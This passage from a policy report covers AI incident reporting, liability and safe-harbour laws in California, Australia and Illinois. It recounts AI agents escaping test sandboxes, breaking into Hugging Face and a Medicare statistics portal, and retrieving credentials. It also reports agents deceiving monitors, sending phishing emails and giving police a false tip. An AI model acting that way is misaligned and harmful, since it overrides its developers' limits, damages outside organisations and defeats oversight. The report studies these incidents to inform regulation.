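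Snow's answer is right for three of the four categories but doubtful for the fourth. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her office still says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents qualified.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack, KQED reported. OpenAI may therefore have informed officials without filing a report under SB 53. It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Office received a report, because such reports are confidential. New York's law was not yet in force.

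Cal OES runs a confidential online portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. It must produce its first anonymised summary from 1 January 2027. If the office and developers read the definition as Snow does, that summary may omit the year's best-known AI incidents.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Governor Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend changes. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results on 18 November, including wider incident reporting and a power for the state to order a model shut down in an emergency.

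Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on 7 December. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would extend reporting to loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report to the government, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would also lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The extension to loss-of-control incidents would bring the July attack within the law, but the lower threshold would do little for a hacked company, since most break-ins injure no one.

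Congress could block the state reporting rules. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), but nobody has formally introduced it. Illinois also has a law based on SB 53, and Australia is planning its own reporting duty.

### What a report can achieve

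The most immediate use of incident reports is to warn people who can still protect themselves. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to run a program on Hugging Face's site, six weeks before the attack on the company. If a law had covered that event and OpenAI's staff had discovered it the same day, OpenAI would have had to report it by 29 May under a 72-hour deadline, or by 10 June under a 15-day deadline. A report by either date would have left Hugging Face about a month to search for other exposed credentials.

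But this works only if somebody tells Hugging Face. SB 53 lets Cal OES and the attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list doesn't include victims, and the Act doesn't require the developer to contact them. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers steal certain personal data, so a business hacked by a developer's agent may have to notify its customers even though the Act doesn't require the developer to notify the business.

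Reports can also help companies learn from one another. If Anthropic had noticed its January incident at the time and reported it, an official could have asked which other developers used Irregular. Irregular might then have cut off internet access before Anthropic's and Google's models broke into more organisations that spring.

Legislators need the information too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts early but leaves the public exposed if it waits. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. In 2026, lawmakers got most of such evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic's publications, and the companies chose what to include.

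Finally, courts can use reports as evidence. A dated report can prove that a company knew about an escape before it ran the next test, which is one of the hardest things for the plaintiffs in the California cases to establish. If a reporting law had covered OpenAI's incidents, California's attorney general could have had a basic record of each one without a subpoena.

### Why incidents go unreported

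A narrow definition is the simplest reason, but even under a broad one, Anthropic's January incident wouldn't have been reported promptly, because the company didn't discover it until seven months later. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its old transcripts faces no deadline for incidents it would have found there. A developer that pays for such searches can therefore take on reporting duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

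A legislature can force American companies to report incidents because companies, unlike individuals, cannot refuse to hand over information on the ground that it might incriminate them. But a company that fears the consequences of reporting can still describe an event as minor or take its time deciding what happened. New York's deadline starts when the developer "determines" that an incident occurred, which gives the developer's lawyers some room to keep investigating. California's SB 53 keeps reports out of public records requests but does not prevent a prosecutor or plaintiff from using them as evidence.

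Congress chose stronger protection in a 2022 law on hacking of critical infrastructure such as power and water. The law provides for operators to report serious attacks and bars anyone from using the report as evidence in a lawsuit, but the underlying logs and messages remain available. A similar rule would suit AI incidents because the tile wholesaler mainly needs the logs. The wholesaler would lose a convenient summary but would be more likely to learn that the logs exist.

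A law can also produce too many reports. American banks, casinos, securities firms and money transfer businesses must report suspicious transactions. They risk heavy penalties if they miss one but face almost no consequences for reporting a harmless one. They filed about 4.6 million reports in 2023, far more than investigators could follow up. An AI law that covered every attempt to leave a sandbox might have a similar effect, because agents try many different actions during a hacking test.

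This danger is easy to exaggerate for events that reach outsiders. Anthropic searched its old transcripts and found only four serious events of this kind. Even if OpenAI had reported all of its roughly 80 losses of control, one official could have read the reports in a few days.

### How aviation persuades people to report

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a hill. The airline warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. On 1 December a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

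The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots to report near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports instead. Pilots, controllers and others still send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts.

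The reporter gets something in return. If the FAA later finds out about the same violation from another source, it can record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that:

- the pilot sent the report within ten days
- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years

The FAA also may not use the reports themselves to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who deliberately flies too low gets no protection from filing a report, and a passenger injured in a crash can still sue. Airlines must separately notify accident investigators immediately after a crash or certain serious incidents, and they get no comparable protection in return. Aviation therefore combines confidential reports of near misses with compulsory reports of accidents.

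An AI version might protect an engineer who reported, before anyone was hurt, that a package server gave agents a route to the internet. A confidential channel outside the company would have given the OpenAI responders who identified the message board in June another way to report it. The channel would not have protected OpenAI from liability after its agents entered Hugging Face.

The comparison with NASA's system has weaknesses. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides the pilot's identity because there are so many pilots. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and anyone in the industry would recognize OpenAI from a report about hundreds of agents sharing a message board. NASA's system also protects individuals more than companies, and its reports are voluntary, so they can't be used to measure how often a hazard occurs. California also does less to separate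 receiving reports from punishing people. Cal OES receives the reports, but the attorney general, who collects the penalties, can also pass the reports on, so he evidently has access to them.

The FAA has a closer model for companies. An airline can usually avoid a civil penalty if it promptly discloses an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation and agrees to a lasting fix. A similar rule for AI would reward developers for searching old transcripts, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act does.

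### Security, trade secrets and conflicting deadlines

Developers can object that an incident report could help attackers. A full account of the July attack would have described flaws in JFrog's software and Hugging Face's servers before either company had repaired them. California's legislature exempted the reports from its public records law because of this risk, but a government database can still be hacked. It is better to require less at first and leave the technical details until the flaws are fixed. SB 53's form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the model was in internal use.

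Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because an authority can learn that an agent entered a stranger's database without learning how the developer trained the model. The objection is stronger later in an investigation, when investigators may want the agent's written reasoning, which competitors could use to train their own models. Investigators could inspect these records at the developer's offices instead of keeping copies.

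The complaint about conflicting deadlines is stronger. Suppose a developer's security team suspects on Monday that an agent has entered an outside system, confirms it on Wednesday and finds on Friday that the agent deceived its monitors. California's deadline runs from discovery, New York's from the developer's determination, and the EU code's from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The company's lawyers could spend the week arguing about when each deadline began while the engineers need decisions from them.

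Cal OES can accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own, and New York's new office can also approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. No suitable federal standard exists yet. Until one does, the states could agree on a single form, and a developer could write one short notice in time for the earliest deadline and send it to every authority.

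Very short deadlines make reports less accurate. Anthropic's first public report came six days after it found three incidents, and it left out the deleted user account. Requiring a brief warning within 24 hours and a full report within a few weeks would give developers time to correct and complete their first account. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report, and the EU's code provides for updates and a final report.

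### What the definition would need to say

A law meant to cover testing incidents could define one roughly as follows:

> An event in which a model under training, evaluation or internal use accesses, changes or copies data on a computer outside the test environment without its owner's permission, whether or not anyone is injured.

This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, all four of Anthropic's incidents and Gemini's break-ins. It sets no minimum loss, because a developer often can't estimate the loss within a few days and the victim may not know about it yet. It also covers prototypes. EU legislators would have to state separately that the exclusion for research and testing does not apply once a model affects an outsider.

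The definition still misses harm that requires no access to anyone's computer. In the UK institute's test, agents sent phishing emails and invented identities to pressure a developer. Anthropic's models gave police a false tip. A second part could cover a model that deceives or threatens someone outside the test. The definition should exclude ordinary web searches and downloads from public sites, which would otherwise produce a flood of trivial reports.

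Near misses need a lighter rule. If an agent unexpectedly reaches the internet but doesn't enter an outside system, the developer could record the event and include it in the summary it already sends California every three months. If agents repeatedly escape through the same route, as they did through OpenAI's package server, the developer should have to report it promptly, even if the escapes affect no outsiders.

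The definition would need supporting rules. The deadline should start when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident, so that the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Developers should have to keep logs and search them within a fixed period after each high-risk test, perhaps 30 days, which would have revealed the January incident by March. Outside testers should have to tell the developer about an incident within a day. The developer should also have to notify the affected organisation directly, because California and EU officials will rarely know whom to contact at a small business.

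## Australia: new duties after the Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, and no Australian law required OpenAI to report the breach. Australia now plans to make developers report such incidents and to set up a regulator for AI safety. It is also considering a new criminal offence that would apply regardless of what a developer's staff knew or intended.

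### What the agent was looking for

The agent was working on a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, not taking a hacking test. OpenAI trains and evaluates its models on research questions like those users ask. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company as saying that models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. OpenAI did not intend to release the experimental model, which ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

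The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal, which the agency Services Australia runs. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read source code and internal files, retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

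OpenAI also disclosed activity on two state systems. In New South Wales, a model using a public crime-mapping tool received operational logs and configuration data. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of that information was meant to be open.

### Twelve weeks from the break-in to the email

Most of these dates come from documents tabled in Parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

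| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of old runs. |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's staff see the email. |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists. |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach. |
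| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology. |

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. It emailed the report to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read it for almost 36 hours. The government then took more than a week to tell its senior officials.

The email was also wrong about credentials. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing them, but OpenAI's statement later that month listed them among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email could have left stolen passwords in use.

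Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

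Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor". He said there was a clear indication that the agent had obtained no personal details. The incident can be unacceptable even if its direct effects were minor, because the same method could have done far more damage if used on a database of patients.

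### What the government has decided so far

In September the government ordered a rapid review, which the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran with several other agencies. Albanese released its 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. The full report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, is now public. It finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, and that the government's own procedures, which agencies had designed and tested for malicious attacks, were not built to recognise an incident like this one. Services Australia took part in the review, so the government was partly assessing itself.

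The recommendations cover cooperation with AI companies, incentives for safe development, the government's handling of incidents and the security of its systems. Many are cautiously worded. For example, the government can accept a recommendation to "consider" a measure without adopting the measure.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator | Announced, but needs legislation |
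| Compulsory incident reporting | Albanese says it will happen; recommendation 3 says only "consider" |
| Protection for those who report | Officials are to explore options |
| New criminal offences | Officials are to consider options |
| AI legislation | The government plans to introduce it in 2027 |

Albanese said the regulator would be able to "enforce significant penalties" on AI companies, according to a Reuters report published in The Express Tribune as *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would independently assess models.

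The government has also listed six obligations for AI companies:

- keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

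Reports differ on how firm these obligations are. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) presents them as standards that companies will have to meet. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, says the government would consider them. The second description is safer to rely on until there is a bill. The first obligation matters most for testing incidents, because "every stage" would include prototypes that never go on sale, and the EU's rules probably leave those out.

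### Recommendation 3: a deadline for reports

Recommendation 3 is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". It mentions misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, and neither term requires a death or injury. A law based on this recommendation could therefore cover the Medicare breach, which California's current definition probably would not.

The term "misaligned behaviour" could also cover far too much. A model that cheats on a maths exercise is misaligned, and a developer might see thousands of such cases in a week. The bill will need to specify whether the behaviour must affect someone outside the company, or at least create a serious risk of doing so.

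The recommendation sets no deadline. Australia already gives businesses 72 hours to report a ransom payment to hackers, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) suggests that a rule for AI companies might use the same deadline. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI documented the breach on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Only a duty to monitor agents or search their records would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach.

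OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting. The law should also name a recipient that is staffed at all hours, because a developer could meet a 72-hour deadline by sending its report to an inbox nobody checks until the next day.

### Recommendation 4: how Limited Use protection works

Under Recommendation 4, officials would explore ways to encourage timely reports of AI incidents and near misses. One example is protection for disclosures by developers and others, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections".

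Australia's Parliament created those protections in November 2024, because companies under attack were letting their lawyers decide what to tell the government. They cover information that an affected organisation volunteers to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the official response to major incidents, or to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The agency can put the information to some uses but not others:

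| Use of a voluntary report | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Helping the organisation contain the attack and recover | Yes |
| Warning other likely targets, or briefing ministers | Yes |
| Passing it to police who are investigating a crime | Yes |
| Helping a regulator pursue the organisation for a civil breach, such as poor data security | No |
| Using it as evidence against the organisation in court | Generally no, even in a criminal case |

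The protection covers the report, not the underlying facts. A regulator can still use its own powers to demand the organisation's logs, and a customer can still sue. An organisation can be prosecuted for giving false information.

Officials cannot apply these rules to AI developers unchanged. The law was written for victims, but a developer whose agent broke into someone else's server is reporting its own conduct. The existing protection also covers information given voluntarily, whereas recommendation 3 points towards compulsory reports. The law on ransom payments could help with the second problem, since it requires a business to report a payment but restricts how officials may use the report.

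With this kind of protection, OpenAI could have told the Coordinator in August what little it knew about the Medicare breach without worrying that a regulator would use the early account against it. But Kwon blamed the delay on wanting to establish the facts and did not mention legal risk, so protection alone might not have led to an earlier email.

The rule about police could discourage developers from reporting promptly if Australia also creates a new crime. Prosecutors could not put a protected report before a jury, but detectives could use it to decide which logs to seize. Parliament could address this by making a prompt report count in the company's favour, either as one of the steps a court considers or as grounds for a lower penalty.

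### Recommendation 8: a crime that does not depend on intent

Bot Mutiny cites the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Existing Australian law would make a prosecution difficult for much the same reason as in the United States. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, for example, applies only if a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

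Australian prosecutors have one advantage in that they can prove a company's intention from a corporate culture that tolerated or encouraged the offence, even if no senior manager ordered it. But they must also show that an employee, officer or agent of the company did the prohibited act. "Agent" here means someone authorised to act for the company, which probably does not include software.

Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider two changes, either separately or together. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which might apply to a developer that repeatedly ignored the new regulator. The other is a failure-to-prevent offence. Prosecutors would have to establish that:

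1. the company was responsible for developing an AI model
2. the model engaged in harmful conduct
3. the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm

None of these is about anyone's state of mind. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would still be narrower than strict liability, because a developer that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent even if its agent did a lot of damage.

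The proposed laws would need to define "harmful conduct". The agent in the Medicare case took credentials and internal files but apparently no personal information, and Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws. The offence as described also applies to the company that developed the model, so if an outside firm such as Irregular left a test connected to the internet, the offence would cover its customer, not the firm.

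### What reasonable steps would mean in a test

The main precaution in a hacking test is to seal the network. This works less well for the Medicare task, because the model needed to look things up. A developer could give it saved copies of public websites, but these would lack many of a statistics portal's tables, which the portal produces only on request. A filter that allowed only simple page downloads would have the same drawback.

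So the reasonable steps for research tasks would depend more on instructions and monitoring. The developer could tell the model never to get around access controls, and let it answer "I could not find this" without a penalty. The developer could also run a monitor that stops any agent that starts sending commands to someone else's server. None of these steps would make the model worse at finding published figures.

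What is reasonable also depends on what the company has already seen. A few weeks before the Medicare breach, an OpenAI team had noticed other agents' forbidden internet access. A prosecutor would argue that a reasonable developer would then have checked every project in which agents could reach the web. OpenAI could answer that those agents were working on something else. That answer would be weaker under this offence than under a hacking law, because the court would consider what the company should have done, and poor communication between its teams would count against it.

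### What the bribery offences have shown

Britain has the longest experience with this kind of crime. Prosecutors there used to struggle to convict large companies of bribery because they had to link the bribe to a very senior person. Since 2011, a company has been guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In September 2024, Australia adopted a similar offence for bribes to foreign officials.

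The British offence has produced large settlements. In 2017 Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million over charges that included failing to prevent bribery. The court halved its penalty because of its extraordinary cooperation, although the company had not reported itself. Two years later the Serious Fraud Office closed its investigation of individuals without charging anyone.

Small companies have fared differently. Skansen, a London refurbishment firm, reported its own bribery to the authorities after a new chief executive discovered it. Prosecutors charged the firm anyway, and in 2018 a jury found its basic policies and financial controls inadequate. By then Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment. The case gives other companies little encouragement to report themselves, and it shows that a conviction has little effect on a company with no assets.

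An AI offence would differ from these laws in two ways. First, a company's bribery offence is built on the crime of a person who knowingly paid a bribe. An AI model commits no crime, so the legislation would have to describe the harm itself. Second, the bribery laws require the company to prove that its procedures were adequate, whereas recommendation 8 makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, which the prosecution would normally have to prove. There is a good argument for following the bribery model, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own tests. The risk is that a jury could convict a company that took sensible precautions but kept poor records of them.

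Britain also publishes guidance on what adequate procedures look like. The new regulator would need to publish similar guidance before an AI offence took effect, because no established standard exists for containing an agent smart enough to look for a way out.

### Can fines deter companies this rich?

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. He said "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". His university has a sponsorship agreement with OpenAI, which if anything gave him a reason to be less critical of AI companies.

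Some existing penalties look trivial next to the companies' budgets. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day to review old records for misbehaviour by its agents. California's maximum fine for failing to report an incident is US$1 million, about two days of that spending. Australia's privacy law has a higher maximum of at least A$50 million for a serious breach, or about 70 days of that spending.

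But a fine can deter a company without threatening its survival if it costs more, on average, than the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose proper monitoring of research agents costs A$2 million and the regulator catches one violation in ten. A fine of more than A$20 million would make monitoring the cheaper choice, however rich the developer was. Walsh's claim is more convincing for expensive precautions. If complying meant pausing a training run at a cost of A$100 million, the fine would have to exceed A$1 billion, and few regulators could impose that.

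Parliament could tie the maximum penalty to a company's turnover. The privacy law already has an alternative maximum of 30 per cent of turnover during the period of the breach, but it counts only sales connected with Australia, so it has much less effect on a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere. The new law could count worldwide turnover, as the EU's AI Act does.

The failure-to-prevent offence would not give Walsh what he wants either. As described, it applies to companies, which cannot be imprisoned, so a conviction would mostly lead to another fine. The Rolls-Royce case suggests that executives may go unpunished even when the company pays heavily. Australia's workplace safety laws, by contrast, require senior officers to exercise due diligence themselves, with prison possible in the worst cases. A similar duty for the executive who approves high-risk tests would be closer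 to Walsh's proposal, and fairer than punishing a chief executive simply for holding the job.

### Enforcing Australian law against a company in California

Prison is the hardest penalty to enforce abroad. Extradition from the United States generally requires the conduct to be a serious crime in both countries, and American law has no failure-to-prevent offence for AI. The Hawley–Murphy bill might create an equivalent offence if Congress passes it. American courts also do not normally collect another country's criminal fines.

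Australia's leverage over a developer would therefore depend on what the developer has or wants in the country. OpenAI has Australian customers and a partnership with the local company NextDC for a 612-megawatt data centre in Sydney, which still needs state approval. Anthropic has a local partner for a larger data centre in Queensland. A developer with billions of dollars at stake in Australia would probably pay a fine rather than lose access to the market, though it might contest the fine first. In 2025, X was still contesting a A$610,500 fine from Australia's online safety regulator almost two years after receiving it.

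PM&C's second recommendation is to keep encouraging AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to maximise the government's leverage. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, similarly told the Australian Financial Review that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. The risk is that, after working hard to attract a data centre, a government may not want to prosecute its main tenant.

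The US government could also object. Australia's ban on social media for under-16s and its charges on platforms that carry news have already angered the Trump administration. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the Australian government either does not expect a backlash or has decided that public concern at home matters more.

Reporting is the easiest of the new duties to enforce from a distance, because the large developers say they want it and a late report loses them goodwill with a government whose approval they need. But Australia can only enforce the duty if it learns of an incident, and Kwon's evidence suggests it might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had said nothing.

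## Safe harbours: limiting liability for developers that meet safety conditions

Australia's plan relies mainly on penalties for developers that fail to take precautions. A safe harbour instead limits the liability of developers that meet stated conditions. Legislators have proposed versions in Illinois, California and the US Congress. None of the three has become law with its liability protection intact, and all fit released products better than models under test.

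### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a developer's agent wipes the tile wholesaler's order records and causes a $200,000 loss. The wholesaler can show that the developer carelessly left a gap in its sandbox, but the developer has met every condition of the local safe harbour. The wholesaler's compensation then depends on how the safe harbour is designed.

| Design | Effect in court | What the wholesaler recovers |
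|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | The developer wins even though it was careless | Nothing |
| Presumption of reasonable care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the wholesaler produces evidence that it wasn't | $200,000, if the evidence is good enough |
| Cap on damages, here $150,000 | The developer is liable as usual, up to the cap | $150,000 |
| Protection for disclosures only | The wholesaler can't use the developer's incident report as evidence, but can use its logs | $200,000, if the other evidence proves the case |

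Even "full" immunity usually has an exception for intentional harm, and sometimes for recklessness. It still protects careless developers, and most victims of a testing incident would be able to allege only carelessness.

A presumption is much weaker, because anyone suing for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. A cap matters only for large losses, since lawmakers would normally set it in the millions or billions. Australia's Limited Use rules are an example of the fourth design, which does not affect compensation.

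American lawyers also use "safe harbour" for a rule that lets a developer comply with one law by following equivalent rules elsewhere. Illinois included one in SB 315, the frontier AI law it enacted in the summer of 2026, and California and New York have them too, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). This kind of safe harbour saves a developer from satisfying several governments separately, but doesn't stop a hacked company from suing it.

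### The terms of the three bills

The table summarises the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444; the first version of California's SB 813, as described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025); and the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act.

| | Illinois SB 3444 | California SB 813, first version | RISE Act |
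|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release | Have the model certified by a private body that the attorney general has approved | Publish and update technical documents about the model, and tell professionals its known limits |
| Protection | Immunity for "critical harms" | A complete defence to claims for injury or property damage | Immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses the AI for a client |
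| What removes it | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly | Intentional misconduct | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, or harm caused by a late update |
| Status | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee since 22 May 2026 | Signed on 9 September 2026, without the defence | In committee since June 2025 |

### Illinois SB 3444: immunity only for catastrophes

SB 3444 would have limited developers' liability only for critical harms, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI model that, with no meaningful human intervention, does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An agent that hacked a hospital network on its own could meet the last description.

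The attack on Hugging Face was far below these thresholds, so the bill would not have affected OpenAI's liability for it. Oddly, under the bill a developer might owe nothing for a careless test that caused $1.1 billion of damage, but would owe the full amount if the damage were $900 million.

Suppose that OpenAI's agents had shut down a payment network in July and caused $2 billion of property damage, and that OpenAI had not followed its published safety protocol. The bill requires a developer to have "adhered to" its protocol, so OpenAI would appear to lose its immunity. But the bill offers ways around that requirement:

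- The developer doesn't need a protocol or report for a new model if it reasonably foresees no material difference from one it has already evaluated.
- A developer with a suitable protocol counts as compliant if it "agrees to be bound by" the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act.
- It also counts as compliant if it has an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation.

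OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European code of practice, which comes from Article 56. Under the bill's wording, agreeing to the European requirements seems to be enough, even if the developer then breaks them. OpenAI could therefore have departed from its own plan and still claimed immunity, if it was careless rather than reckless. A court would probably call it reckless if managers knew they were breaking the plan and understood the danger.

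Immunity may also not cover prototypes. The ordinary route requires a transparency report when the developer releases the model, and OpenAI never meant to release the prototype behind most of the July attack. A court could decide that such a model doesn't qualify for immunity, or that the reporting requirement doesn't apply to it. A developer relying on the European route might avoid this question.

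The protocol's required contents are a bigger weakness. A developer must summarise, among other things, its testing procedures, risk thresholds and safeguards, and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but it doesn't have to explain how it will keep an agent inside a test environment. It could therefore follow its protocol perfectly while running hacking tests on a poorly sealed network.

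OpenAI supported the bill. It told Wired that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It also argued against a patchwork of state rules (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261. That bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

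Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is not the usual standard for companies doing highly dangerous things, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic's phrase overstates the bill's reach, because developers would have remained liable for every harm below the threshold.

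Illinois instead chose SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits. OpenAI called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and Anthropic also supported it.

### California SB 813: from a complete defence to a piece of evidence

Senator Jerry McNerney's bill began in 2025 with the idea that private expert bodies could set and check safety standards faster than a government agency. If one of these bodies had certified a model, anyone sued over injury or property damage the model caused, including companies that only used it, would have had a complete defence.

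The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer.

Under that version, a developer could have ignored its own safety plan without losing the defence, as long as the certificate was still valid when the harm happened. The research prototype in the July attack would probably have had no certificate, because the bill was about AI deployed in the state. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was on sale and could have had one. OpenAI might have used the defence for that model's share of the attack, even though it had switched off filters that the certifier had presumably relied on.

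In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with admissible evidence. Proof that the developer had broken its own safety plan would be an obvious rebuttal, so the presumption would not have protected OpenAI for long if California can prove its allegations. It might have helped a developer against a plaintiff with little evidence beyond the break-in itself.

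The final law has neither protection. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If an auditor approved a developer's controls in January and an agent escaped in July, the jury could consider both the approval and the escape. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the state has until 2028 to publish its criteria for approving auditors.

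Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies. Consumer lawyers opposed the original immunity, while business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce objected to unclear terms and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. The 2025 analysis lists neither OpenAI nor Anthropic as a supporter or opponent.

Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules than those in the final law. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a power to block unsafe releases, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

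The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed a good standard. The legislature ended up close to that position, and support for SB 813 grew. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 in January 2026 and 39 to 0 in August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

### The RISE Act: protection when professionals use AI

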